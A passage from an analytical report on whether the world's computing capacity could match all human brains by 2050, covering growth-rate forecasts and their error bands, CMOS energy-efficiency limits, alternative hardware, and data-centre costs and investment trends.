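| Computer performance per dollar, Nordhaus's average for 1940–2001 | 55% | 37,000 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | 4 billion |
| Computing used to train a frontier model | fivefold | 6 × 10^16 |

Small differences in the annual growth rate produce large differences by 2050. Growth of 49% a year gives a result more than seven times as large as growth of 37%. The 49% rate was estimated from twelve quarters of data, and the ends of its confidence interval give results of 1,600 and 190,000. The 2050 result is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 120, even if the underlying rate never changes.

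The choice of series matters far more. The 4-billion-fold growth for chips sold includes a 250,000-fold rise in spending, which could never happen. Without that rise, only the 14,000-fold growth in performance per dollar is left.

If performance per dollar grew 37% a year, the 530-fold gap between the AI chips sold so far and the all-humanity total would more than close by 2050, with no increase in spending. Performance per dollar would have to grow about 2.9-fold every year to close the 90-billion-fold gap for what $1,000 buys by then, which is much faster than any growth on record.

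### Progress as a random walk

A constant growth rate gives a single number for 2050, with no indication of how far off it might be. Farmer and Lafond tried to supply the missing error bars by looking at how forecasts of this kind had done in the past. They modelled the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost in a given year, μ is the average yearly change in y (the drift), and n is a random shock with a standard deviation of K. For an improving technology, μ is negative. Each year the cost changes by the usual percentage plus or minus a random amount, and the next year's change starts from the resulting cost.

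The more common approach draws a straight line through the logarithms of past costs and treats each year's departure from it as temporary, so a bad year has no effect on the forecast. In a random walk, a bad year sets the technology back permanently, so forecast errors accumulate over time.

To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond start from the latest cost and continue at the average rate of the past m years. The variance of the error is K² × A, where

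A = τ + τ²/m

The τ term is there because each future year adds another shock. The τ²/m term comes from not knowing the true drift, since an estimate from m years of noisy data is always somewhat wrong and that error accumulates with each year of the forecast. With 10 years of data, the two terms are equal for a 10-year forecast, and the drift term is larger for any longer forecast.

They tested the formula by hindcasting, which means making a forecast from a past date using only the data available then, and checking it against what happened. They began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount, including transistors, solar panels, titanium and Japanese beer. They made 6,391 forecasts, each using six years of data and looking up to 20 years ahead.

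The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attributed the excess to autocorrelation, a tendency for a year of unusually fast progress to follow another. They added a parameter, θ, to account for it. With θ set to 0.63 for every technology, the predicted errors matched the actual ones well at nearly all horizons. It is fairly impressive that one simple model works for both beer and computer memory, although they chose θ to fit the same errors they used to judge the model.

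Transistors are the natural example for computing. Their costs had a K of 0.24, and the record is 38 years long. For a forecast from 2026 to 2050:

A = 24 + 24²/38 = 39.2

standard error of the logarithm = 0.24 × √39.2 = 1.50

A 95% band extends about two standard errors each way, and e^(2 × 1.50) is about 20, so the true cost in 2050 would have a 95% chance of being within a factor of about 20 of the forecast. With the autocorrelation estimated for transistors alone (θ = 0.19), the factor is about 30. With the value fitted to all the technologies together (θ = 0.63), it is about 55.

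At 37% growth a year, an error of up to 30-fold in either direction turns the multiple of 1,900 into a range from about 60 to 57,000. That range is moderate for a problem of this scale. An error of 20-fold is 4.3 doublings, which would move the date of reaching a given level of computing by seven or eight years at 49% growth and by nine or ten at 37%.

The band should probably be wider for AI chips, because transistor prices fell unusually steadily for a technology that improved so quickly. In the study, technologies that improved faster tended to have larger shocks, and a typical one improving at 49% a year would have a K of about 0.32. That would make the band about 50-fold, even without autocorrelation.

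The length of the record matters more. The 20-fold figure assumes 38 years of data, but the 49% growth rate is based on only three. Setting m = 3 in the formula raises A from 39 to 216 and widens the band to about a thousandfold in each direction. That calculation doesn't account for how poorly K can be estimated from three years of data. Extending the current rate to 2050 therefore requires either estimating it from a much longer record or accepting an error of that size.

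### What the error band leaves out

Farmer and Lafond's main tests stop at 20 years. In an appendix, they extend the tests to 73 years and find no significant change, but few technologies have records that long. Of the 53 series, only six are long enough to test a 24-year forecast: transistors, DRAM (a type of computer memory), solar panels, magnesium, aluminium and milk. At long horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, but there were too few data to be confident in this pattern.

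The way the researchers selected technologies may make their results look better than they are. They judged whether a technology was improving from its whole record, including the years they later tried to predict in their hindcasts. A technology that improved for a decade and then got worse could therefore have been excluded before the test. Nuclear power was one of the 13 technologies they excluded, because its costs had mostly risen.

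The model also leaves out physical limits, which matters more for a forecast to 2050. Its shocks are as likely to speed growth as to slow it, so they partly cancel over the years. A lower limit on the energy a transistor needs would slow growth every year once it began to matter. The error estimates include the effects of past breaks in trend, but not those of a final physical limit, because computing has not yet reached one.

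With 37% growth and the transistor's volatility, the model gives less than one chance in a thousand that performance per dollar will be no better in 2050 than it is today. Few people who worry about the end of Moore's law would accept those odds. The band is best read as the error to expect if the process that drove past progress continues. Estimating the chance that it won't continue requires physics and economics.

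### Other curves through the same data

Kurzweil based his 2050 date on the argument that the rate of exponential growth in computing is itself growing exponentially. He therefore expected $1,000 to buy computing power equal to that of all human brains by 2050. At rates like those of recent decades, $1,000 would buy millions of times less than that.

In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested whether growth had accelerated in six long series covering data storage, data transmission and calculation, most of them going back to the nineteenth century. They used only machines that set a record when they appeared. They rejected a constant growth rate in all six series because doubling times had shrunk, so Kurzweil was right that growth had accelerated.

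Nagy and colleagues could not tell which accelerating curve was correct. Kurzweil's double exponential fitted the data reasonably well, as did a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a particular date, and two ordinary exponentials joined at a break. The curves lie close together over the period with data and then, in the researchers' words, "diverge wildly". The two exponentials with a break generally scored best, but the researchers expected them to forecast poorly, since a trend that has broken once could break again.

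More recent data count against continued acceleration. Kurzweil's curve requires growth to keep speeding up, but Coyle and Hampton found that it has slowed since the mid-2010s. No current estimate of the growth rate for AI chips is clearly higher than Nordhaus's average for 1940 to 2001. A long record can show acceleration overall even if growth started slowly, sped up and then slowed in recent years.

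Wright's law relates a product's cost to cumulative production, the total number ever made, rather than to time. Each time cumulative production doubles, the cost falls by a constant percentage. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested the law by hindcasting on 51 products and technologies and found that it forecast about as well as a simple time trend. The reason is mostly arithmetical. If cumulative production grows by a steady percentage each year, it doubles at regular intervals, so a fixed percentage fall in cost per doubling is also a fixed percentage fall per year.

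The two laws give different forecasts when production growth slows, as it would if spending on AI chips levelled off. If the total computing power ever sold grows 2.5-fold a year, it doubles about 1.3 times a year, so 49% annual growth in performance per dollar is equivalent to 35% per doubling. If spending flattened and the total doubled only every five years, performance per dollar would grow by about 6% a year. Over 24 years it would increase fourfold, compared with 14,000-fold at 49% a year.

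The numbers are illustrative, since they rest on three years of data and chipmakers also learn from making other kinds of chip. But they show that treating price-performance as independent of spending, as the split above does, may be too optimistic. A plateau in spending would slow progress if making more chips is what makes them cheaper. But if chips get cheaper for other reasons and people buy more as a result, progress could continue at the same pace. Lafond and colleagues leave open which explanation is right, and cite other researchers who found large improvements in technologies whose production grew little.

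Many technologies follow an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all as they approach a ceiling. A standard formula is

performance = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where k sets the early growth rate and t₀ is the year performance reaches half the ceiling. Far below the ceiling, this is almost the same as exponential growth. At a tenth of the ceiling the S-curve is only 10% below the exponential, which would be easy to miss when a typical yearly shock to transistor prices is 24%. With early growth of 49% a year, it takes only about five and a half more years to get from a tenth of the ceiling to half of it, and by then growth has fallen to 22% a year. A smooth record is therefore weak evidence that the ceiling is far away.

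### Whether a new technology takes over

Kurzweil accepted that individual technologies level off, but argued that a new one takes over when the old one stalls, so the overall trend continues. Computing has been through several such changes. Nordhaus lists seven stages: hand calculation, mechanical machines, electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and microprocessors. An engineer who worked out the limits of electrical relays in 1940 would have learned almost nothing about the computers of 1970.

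This is the best argument for looking past the limits of CMOS, but it supports less than Kurzweil needed, because the changes of technology did not keep the growth rate constant. Performance improved perhaps tenfold in a century while mechanical and electromechanical calculators were replacing hand calculation, then by 55% a year in the electronic stages. If a change of technology can alter the growth rate that much, a later one can presumably reduce it.

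The examples are also few and old. Vacuum-tube computers appear in Nordhaus's data from 1942 to 1961, transistor computers from 1956 to 1979, and microprocessors from 1971 onwards. The microprocessor stage has now lasted 55 years, longer than the relay, vacuum-tube and transistor stages together. In that time the industry has relied mainly on improving the same kind of device, so recent decades don't show what happens when that device stops improving.

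In other industries, a new technology does not always continue its predecessor's progress. Farmer and Lafond compare nuclear and solar power, two ways of generating electricity that emerged at about the same time. The price of a solar panel fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, while the cost of nuclear electricity rose two- or threefold.

Transistor computers were in use five years before the last vacuum-tube machines in Nordhaus's data, and microprocessors were in use eight years before the last computers built from separate transistors. These dates suggest that if a replacement for CMOS is to carry the trend to 2050, it should appear in working computers before CMOS stalls. It would also have to compete on price with an industry that has spent half a century making silicon chips cheaper.

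## How far energy use per operation can fall

A machine's power draw is its speed multiplied by the energy each operation uses. At the efficiency of an H100, 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s would take about 6 terawatts, more than the world's power stations generate on average. CMOS chips could probably become about 200 times more efficient than an H100 at the same precision. At recent rates of improvement, they would reach that limit before 2050, so the date also depends on whether another technology is ready by then.

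### Where a chip's energy goes

A CMOS chip represents a 1 by charging a small part of a circuit to the supply voltage, and a 0 by draining the charge away. Each cycle of charging and draining turns C × V² of energy into heat, where V is the supply voltage and C is the capacitance, the charge the part holds per volt. Both the transistors and the wires between them have capacitance. The chip also loses energy to current that leaks through transistors that are off.

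Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, collected typical figures for energy use in recent chips. The table gives them in femtojoules (10^-15 joules).

| Event | Energy (femtojoules) |
|---|---|
| Switching a logic gate | 0.1 to 100 |
| One 16-bit FLOP | about 150 |
| Sending a bit across a chip | 600 |
| Sending a bit to another chip | 1,000 to 10,000 |
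| Reading a bit from main memory | about 5,000 |

An H100 draws 700 watts at 10^15 FLOP/s, or 700 femtojoules for each 16-bit FLOP. The arithmetic accounts for only about a fifth of this. Reading one 16-bit number from main memory uses as much energy as 500 FLOP, so a chip is efficient only if it uses each number many times after fetching it.

Wires use a growing share of a chip's energy because they benefit less from shrinking. A smaller transistor has less capacitance, but a centimetre of wire has had about the same capacitance for at least 15 years, and chips now contain kilometres of it. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) attributes up to half of this energy to transistors and half to wires.

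In the early 2000s, the chip industry predicted in its roadmap that leakage would soon use more power than switching. If the H100's 80 billion transistors were of the older flat type, they could leak about 520 watts. Manufacturers avoided this by moving to FinFETs, in which the gate wraps around a raised fin and shuts off the current much more completely. Ho and colleagues calculate that the same number of FinFETs could leak as little as 0.01 watts, and they leave leakage out of their estimate of the limit.

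### Why smaller transistors stopped cutting power

For about three decades, shrinking transistors reduced their energy use almost automatically. The engineer Robert Dennard explained why in 1974, and the National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) sets out the arithmetic. In each generation, engineers shrank a transistor's dimensions and voltage by a factor of 1.4. Capacitance fell by the same factor, so the energy per switch, which is proportional to C × V², fell by 1.4³, or about 2.7. Twice as many transistors fitted in the same area, and each could switch 1.4 times as fast. The heat from each square millimetre therefore stayed the same (2 × 1.4 ÷ 2.7 is about 1).

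Past reductions in energy per operation depended on lowering the voltage, which became difficult around 2003. A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a threshold, but some current still leaks through below it because heat gives some electrons enough energy to pass. At room temperature, this leakage falls at best tenfold for every 60 millivolts the gate voltage drops below the threshold. At that rate, lowering the threshold by 180 millivolts would increase leakage a thousandfold. If engineers lower only the supply voltage, the transistor becomes slower.

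*Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues) showed that designers now choose both voltages to balance speed against energy use. At the best balance, leakage reaches about 30% of switching power. Fast chips may therefore leak far more than the 0.01 watts above, but adding 30% would make little difference to a limit that is uncertain by a factor of five.

*Trends in Processor Architecture* (2018) reports that voltage fell by about 15% per generation, not the 30% that Dennard's rules called for. If capacitance still falls by 30%, the energy per switch halves; under the full rules, it would fall by two-thirds. With twice as many transistors switching 1.4 times as fast, heat per square millimetre would rise about 40% per generation. Chipmakers responded by holding clock speeds to a few billion cycles per second, using many slower processors in parallel and leaving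 parts of each chip idle. In 2004, Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor because it would have needed awkward cooling.

### Estimating the CMOS limit

Ho and colleagues estimated the least energy a 4-bit operation could take on a CMOS chip designed entirely for efficiency. They added the costs of transistors and wires:

energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

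*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) starts from the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, and the lost entropy has to leave as heat. The minimum is k × T × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, or 2.87 × 10^-21 joules at 300 kelvin. (The paper prints 4 × 10^-21, which omits the ln 2, but the error is too small to matter here.) The paper puts a modern computer's switching energy at about 10^-17 joules, roughly 3,500 times the limit.

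A transistor working at the Landauer limit would be useless, because thermal noise would constantly flip it. The chance that noise pushes a bit over an energy barrier E is roughly e^(−E/kT) on each attempt. At the Landauer limit, where E is kT ln 2, that chance is one half. *Predictive first-principles simulations* gives 100 kT as the minimum for reliable logic, which lowers the chance to about 10^-44. Ho and colleagues use a range of 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules per switch. The lower end is only about 7 kT, which implies roughly one error in 1,400 attempts. Neural networks might tolerate that error rate, but a chip's control circuits could not.

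The estimate of the number of switches starts from a published design for a 4-bit multiplier, which needs about 300 transistors. About 10% of a chip's transistors typically switch in each cycle, so the minimum is 30 switches. Real chips have large overheads for control and flexibility. The H100 has 148,000 transistors per 16-bit operation, while a bare 16-bit multiplier would need about 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip serves 16-bit arithmetic, the overhead is tenfold, so the upper end of the range is 3,000 switches.

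| Quantity | Most efficient | Least efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10^-20 J | 10^-18 J |
| Transistors switched per FLOP | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10^-11 farads | 2 × 10^-10 farads |
| Wire length per transistor | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Wires charged per FLOP | 30 | 3,000 |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

The estimates for capacitance range from today's value to a tenth of it. The low end is optimistic, since better insulating materials alone could reduce capacitance about fourfold at most. In theory, a transistor can work at 36 millivolts, but its on and off currents would then differ so little that correcting errors would probably cancel the energy savings.

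At the geometric midpoint of each range, the transistors use about 5 × 10^-17 joules per operation and the wires use about the same, for a total of about 10^-16 joules, or about 9 × 10^15 FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew values at random from the ranges many times and got a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule. Their mean is lower because a high energy value for either transistors or wires is enough to make the total high.

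The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five, so about two-thirds of the probability lies between 9 × 10^14 and 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues assume that multiplication energy grows with the square of the number of bits, so the 16-bit limit is 16 times lower, or 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule. This is 207 times the efficiency of an H100.

The estimate counts only wires as short as those inside an arithmetic unit. It leaves out moving data to and from main memory, which is among the largest uses of energy today. A real machine's energy efficiency would probably improve by much less than 207-fold unless its programs needed very little data from memory.

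*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is much more pessimistic and puts the CMOS floor at about 100 femtojoules per operation, or 10^13 operations per joule. But it doesn't specify the precision, and the newest machines already use less energy than that per 4-bit operation. Nvidia lists 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s at 4 bits for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its 2026 Rubin chips, which works out to 71 femtojoules per operation for the whole site.

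At 16 bits, the same site would perform 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, 184 times below the CMOS limit. The site also powers cooling, networking and other equipment, so the gap is smaller for the chips alone. It is about 75-fold if the chips use 40% of the power, a share that Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports as typical. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that Nvidia's B200, a chip widely used in 2025, does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020. That puts the B200 at about 2.3 × 10^12 FLOP per joule at 16 bits, about 125 times below the limit.

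### The power needed for 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s

| Machine | Precision | FLOP per joule | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, chip only | 16-bit | 1.4 × 10^12 | 6 terawatts |
| Rubin, whole site | 16-bit | 1.6 × 10^12 | 5 terawatts |
| Rubin, whole site | 4-bit | 1.4 × 10^13 | 570 gigawatts |
| CMOS limit, chip only | 16-bit | 2.9 × 10^14 | 27 gigawatts |
| CMOS limit, chip only | 4-bit | 4.7 × 10^15 | 2 gigawatts |
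| Eight billion human brains | none | 5 × 10^13 (assumed) | 160 gigawatts |

Better hardware accounts for only 207-fold of the drop in power from 6 terawatts to 2 gigawatts. The other 16-fold comes from using 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, so it would be misleading to quote the full drop without mentioning the change in precision. Carlsmith guessed that 8 bits would be enough to do a brain's tasks, and at that precision chips at the CMOS limit would draw about 7 gigawatts.

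At the CMOS limit, the chips in a machine matching all human brains would use 7 gigawatts. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to cover cooling, networking and everything else on a site, which brings the total to about 17 gigawatts. That is less than the roughly 30 gigawatts that all the AI chips sold through 2025 need by the same method.

At the central estimate of the computing power needed to match a brain, human brains are about 35 times as energy-efficient as the H100, but CMOS chips at the limit would be more efficient than brains at any precision in the table. If matching one brain instead takes 10^17 FLOP/s, a machine matching all human brains would need 170 gigawatts at the 4-bit limit, almost the same as the brains themselves use.

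### When efficiency growth would reach the limit

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the faster of two recent trends. In the slower one, efficiency doubles every 3.0 years, or grows 26% a year. The table shows when each trend would reach the limit, starting from the H100's release in 2022.

| CMOS limit relative to H100 | At 40% a year | At 26% a year |
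|---|---|---|
| 41-fold (one standard deviation low) | 2033 | 2038 |
| 207-fold (central) | 2038 | 2045 |
| 1,040-fold (one standard deviation high) | 2043 | 2052 |

If uncertainty about the limit follows a bell curve in orders of magnitude, growth of 26% a year has about a 24% chance of continuing to 2050 without reaching the limit. At 40% a year, the chance is below 1%. Progress would probably slow as chips approached the limit, so growth at these rates would end somewhat earlier than this calculation implies.

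The CMOS limit also matters for forecasts based on price-performance. If computing power per dollar grew 49% a year, it would rise 14,000-fold by 2050. The efficiency of Rubin chips can rise at most about 184-fold before reaching the limit, so each dollar of hardware would draw at least 76 times as much power as today, and electricity would become the main cost of computing.

Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in 2023 at about $30,000 and the cost of five years of electricity for it at about $3,000. If energy efficiency improved 207-fold, the electricity for the same computing would cost about $14.50 at constant electricity prices. Even if the chips were free, the total cost could then fall no more than about 2,300-fold. If computing per dollar grew 49% a year, it would reach that limit by about 2042.

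### The industry roadmap

The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, the chip industry's forecast, projects much smaller improvements than the CMOS limit allows. The 2022 edition, which runs to 2037, projects that gate pitch (the spacing between neighbouring transistors' gates) will fall from 48 to 38 nanometres and supply voltage from roughly 0.7 volts today to 0.6. It projects no reduction in wire capacitance per centimetre.

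If wires shorten in proportion to gate pitch, the energy needed to charge each one would fall only about 1.7-fold by 2037. If energy efficiency kept doubling every three years, it would improve 32-fold over the same 15 years. Most of that improvement would have to come from charging fewer wires per operation, by specialising chips further or moving data less. Judging by the overhead in an H100, this might give a tenfold gain, but no designer could remove all of that overhead, and shorter number formats can add little more.

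Industry roadmaps have been both too pessimistic and too optimistic. They predicted a leakage crisis that FinFETs prevented. They also predicted 10-gigahertz processors for a generation of chips that ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz, according to *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014).

### Ways past the CMOS limit

The estimate's largest assumption is that a chip loses the energy stored in a circuit each time it switches. Reversible computing can avoid much of this loss. If the supply raises the voltage gradually over a time t, the heat falls to roughly C × V² × RC/t, where R is the circuit's resistance. Switching ten times more slowly wastes about a tenth as much energy, but matching the original speed then takes ten times as many circuits. That isn't worthwhile while an H100 costs ten times as much as its electricity, but it would be much more attractive if hardware became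 thousands of times cheaper and electricity did not.

To avoid the Landauer limit too, a reversible computer must not erase bits, so it has to keep intermediate results or compute backwards to undo them. Engineers have built small reversible circuits from superconductors, which carry current without resistance when very cold. Markov describes some that ran at 4 kelvin and dissipated less energy than the Landauer limit, but apparently could not be scaled up.

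*Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites a superconducting 8-bit adder from 2019 that dissipates 24 kT per junction. At 4 kelvin this is about 10^-21 joules, thousands of times less than a switch in a modern computer uses. But even a perfect refrigerator would use about 70 joules to remove one joule of heat at that temperature. Including refrigeration, each junction uses at least 10^-19 joules, which is within the range Ho and colleagues give for an ideal CMOS switch. Superconductors could therefore be a big improvement on today's chips, but this evidence doesn't clearly show that they are better than CMOS at its limit, and an 8-bit adder is far simpler than an AI chip.

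Analogue computing uses physics to do the arithmetic. In one approach, a voltage across a resistor produces a current proportional to the voltage multiplied by the conductance, and currents meeting on a wire add together. Neural networks consist mostly of multiplications and additions, and the resistors can store the network's connection strengths, so the chip doesn't need to fetch them. Networks also tolerate errors, so devices can work below the 100 kT floor. But each extra bit of precision requires halving the noise, and converting results back to digital form uses energy. Markov thought that new analogue designs, which appear often, fail to address long-standing doubts about their scale and reliability.

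Optical computing faces the same conversion problem when it uses light for arithmetic. The case for using light to carry data is stronger, because sending a bit to another chip electrically takes many times as much energy as a 16-bit FLOP. Intel showed a 100-gigabit-per-second optical link in 2013 as a replacement for copper cables between neighbouring chips. Such links make large machines more efficient, but they don't reduce the energy used by each multiplication.

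Stacking chips vertically also shortens the distance data must travel, and AI chips already use stacked memory. Markov calculates that spreading a computation through three dimensions could reduce its time from t steps to about t^(3/4). That would reduce 100 million steps to one million, but only with unlimited layers, and the middle layers of a stack are hard to cool. With two or three layers, he expects the main gains to be in manufacturing and in moving data on and off the chip.

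*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) puts the chance of transistors becoming 100,000 times more energy-efficient within 20 years at well under 1%. That agrees with Ho and colleagues, whose limit allows only a few hundredfold improvement. It also argues that no new material or manufacturing trick can beat the 60-millivolt rule for field-effect transistors. That claim is too strong, because tunnelling transistors, in which electrons pass through an energy barrier instead of over it, can in principle switch more sharply than the rule allows. So far, though, they have tended to carry too little current to compete on speed.

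Past changeovers overlapped by five to eight years, so if CMOS reaches its limit around 2038, a successor should probably be in use by about 2030 to 2033. Optical links and stacked memory could be ready by then, but they mainly reduce the energy used to move data. Reversible and superconducting logic could reduce the energy used by the operations themselves, but they seem unlikely to go from small test circuits to a competitive industry in under a decade.

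### Why quantum computers don't help with general FLOP/s

A quantum computer can hold many possible values at once, but measuring it returns only one outcome. A quantum algorithm must therefore make wrong answers cancel, which people know how to do only for particular problems, such as factoring large numbers. Quantum computers may also help to simulate molecules. Markov notes that quantum computers are no faster for sorting and many other ordinary tasks.

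Neural networks would therefore run much more slowly on a quantum computer, not faster, because quantum devices are fragile and need many physical parts and operations to protect each piece of information from errors. A quantum computer used for factoring could be extremely valuable and still add almost nothing towards 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s.

### Ultimate physical limits

Much looser limits apply to any conceivable computer. At 300 kelvin, the Landauer limit allows 3.48 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule, according to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026). The paper cautions against reading this as FLOP per joule, because each FLOP involves many bit operations. If a 4-bit FLOP erased only four bits, the limit would be 8.7 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. The all-humanity total would then need about 90 kilowatts, roughly 18,000 times less than at the CMOS limit.

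The amount of heat Earth can shed also limits computing. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, applies Ho and colleagues' efficiency limit to an energy budget of 1% of what Earth radiates in a year. This gives a maximum of 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, or about 6 × 10^30 FLOP/s, roughly 800,000 times the total for all human brains.

The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated how fast quantum mechanics would let a computer run if it could use all the energy in its mass. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015) gives his result for one kilogram as 10^51 operations per second. Reaching that rate from a chip with 10^15 FLOP/s would take 120 doublings, or 240 years at one every two years. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman considered how much energy a civilisation could ever collect in an expanding universe, and Markov reports that their limit would let Moore's law continue for 600 years. These limits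 are too distant to affect a forecast for 2050.

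## Money, electricity and chip factories

A machine with 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s at 16 bits would be equivalent to 8 billion H100s. At $50,000 each, including buildings and power equipment, they would cost $400 trillion. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts world output for 2026 at $126 trillion in the *Statistical Appendix* (2026) to its April outlook, so the machine would cost a little over three years of world output.

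### Checking the price of one unit

The $50,000 figure comes from a data centre that Amazon built in New Carlisle, Indiana, where the AI company Anthropic uses the chips. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the site had 700,000 H100-equivalents and cost $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent. The latest figures, in Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, lower this to $48,000. The table also includes two sites in Memphis, from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* and *Colossus 2*, and the planned extension at New Carlisle.

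| Site | H100-equivalents | Capital cost | Cost per unit | Watts per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, October 2026 | 818,000 | $39.3 billion | $48,000 | 1,270 |
| Colossus 1, June 2026 | 276,000 | $12.9 billion | $47,000 | 1,230 |
| New Carlisle extension, due 2028 | 928,000 | $33.6 billion | $36,000 | 960 |
| Colossus 2, August 2026 | 1,112,000 | $35.8 billion | $32,000 | 850 |

At the price of Colossus 2, which uses newer Nvidia chips, the machine would cost about $260 trillion.

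These prices all depend on one assumed rate. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives every site a capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the power that goes to the computing equipment itself. Of this, $26 billion pays for servers and networks, and $12 billion for the building, land and utility works. A unit at Colossus 2 is therefore cheaper only because it uses fewer watts. Epoch AI justifies the flat rate by observing that the cost of AI chips per watt has barely changed over time.

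A flat cost per watt seems to conflict with the earlier finding that computing per dollar doubles every 2.1 years and computing per watt every 3.0. But over three years, those trends would lower the cost per watt by only about a quarter, which would be easy to miss in noisy prices. Over 24 years they would lower it about 11-fold, so assuming a flat rather than a falling cost per watt makes a large difference by 2050.

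### The bill after 24 years of cheaper chips

If every part of the $400 trillion fell in price as fast as chips have, the total would drop to $210 billion after 24 years in which computing per dollar grew 37% a year, or to $28 billion if it grew 49% a year. Four companies together now spend $210 billion in a quarter.

But about $126 trillion of the bill is for construction. A data centre needs concrete, copper, transformers, cooling equipment and electricians, and none of these has become 37% more productive every year. Power stations have no common trend, as the contrast between solar and nuclear power showed. Epoch AI's estimate includes them only if the owner builds them on site.

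Construction can still become cheaper per operation, because more efficient chips need less power and cooling. At the CMOS limit, the machine's chips would draw 27 gigawatts at 16-bit precision. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.74 to cover the rest of the servers and the network, which gives 47 gigawatts of IT power. The last two rows of the table use that figure.

| Assumption about 2050 | Chips improve 37% a year | Chips improve 49% a year |
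|---|---|---|
| Everything gets cheaper at the chip rate | $210 billion | $28 billion |
| Only servers get cheaper; construction per unit costs the same as today | $126 trillion | $126 trillion |
| Servers get cheaper at the chip rate; construction costs $12 billion per gigawatt at the CMOS limit | $710 billion | $580 billion |
| The whole site costs $38 billion per gigawatt at the CMOS limit | $1.8 trillion | $1.8 trillion |

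The last two rows are the most believable. In the third, construction makes up most of the bill, so the choice between 37% and 49% hardly matters. In the fourth, the cost per watt stays at today's level. If world output grows 2.4% a year after inflation, it will reach about $220 trillion in 2050, and $1.8 trillion would be less than 1% of that. If the CMOS limit turns out five times worse than the central estimate, the bill rises to $9 trillion, or 4% of world output.

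The owner would also have to keep replacing the chips. Google's parent company, Alphabet, estimates a useful life of six years for its servers and networking equipment, and between seven and 40 years for its data centres. At today's prices, replacing the machine's servers every six years would cost about $46 trillion a year, more than a third of world output. If the whole site cost $1.8 trillion, replacing the servers would cost about $200 billion a year.

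### How long spending can outgrow the economy

Buyers could also get there sooner by spending more. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX*, a quarterly tally of their capital spending (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is about 0.6% of world output. Some of it has little to do with AI. For example, Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion the company invested in the third quarter. But the total leaves out every other buyer. Epoch AI expects AI investment worldwide to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, or 0.8% of world output by the IMF's figures.

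Capital spending by the four largest cloud companies has been growing about 70% a year. Fitzgerald considers it likely that they will spend $1 trillion in 2027, which would imply 35% growth. The IMF forecasts that world output in dollars, including inflation, will grow about 4.6% a year to 2031. The table shows the first year in which AI investment would exceed a given share of world output if it grew at 70% or 35% a year.

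| Starting point in 2026 | Growth per year | Exceeds 1% of output | Exceeds 10% of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies, $730 billion | 70% | 2028 | 2032 |
| Four companies, $730 billion | 35% | 2029 | 2038 |
| All AI investment, $1 trillion | 70% | 2027 | 2032 |
| All AI investment, $1 trillion | 35% | 2027 | 2036 |

AI investment could pass 1% of world output without meeting any particular limit. A 10% share would be hard to sustain, because the world invests only about a quarter of its output in everything, including houses, roads and factories. Halving the growth rate delays the 10% mark by only four to six years. Unless AI makes the economy grow much faster, spending can probably outgrow output only until some time in the 2030s. From then until 2050, growth in computing would have to come mainly from better price-performance.

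Investors may end it sooner. The four companies' free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell to $62 billion over the year to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion (Chittum, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, 2026). The companies have turned to outside money. Together with Oracle, they issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026 (LaC News24, *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, 2026), and Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares (Business Standard, *AI capex boom*, 2026). Alphabet's share price fell 13% in a day after its October results.

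None of this has slowed spending yet. Alphabet alone has signed purchase commitments worth $924 billion, more than four times its planned investment for 2026. The article on Wall Street's reaction also cites a Bank of America estimate that the big cloud companies could invest up to $1.16 trillion in 2027.

### Electricity

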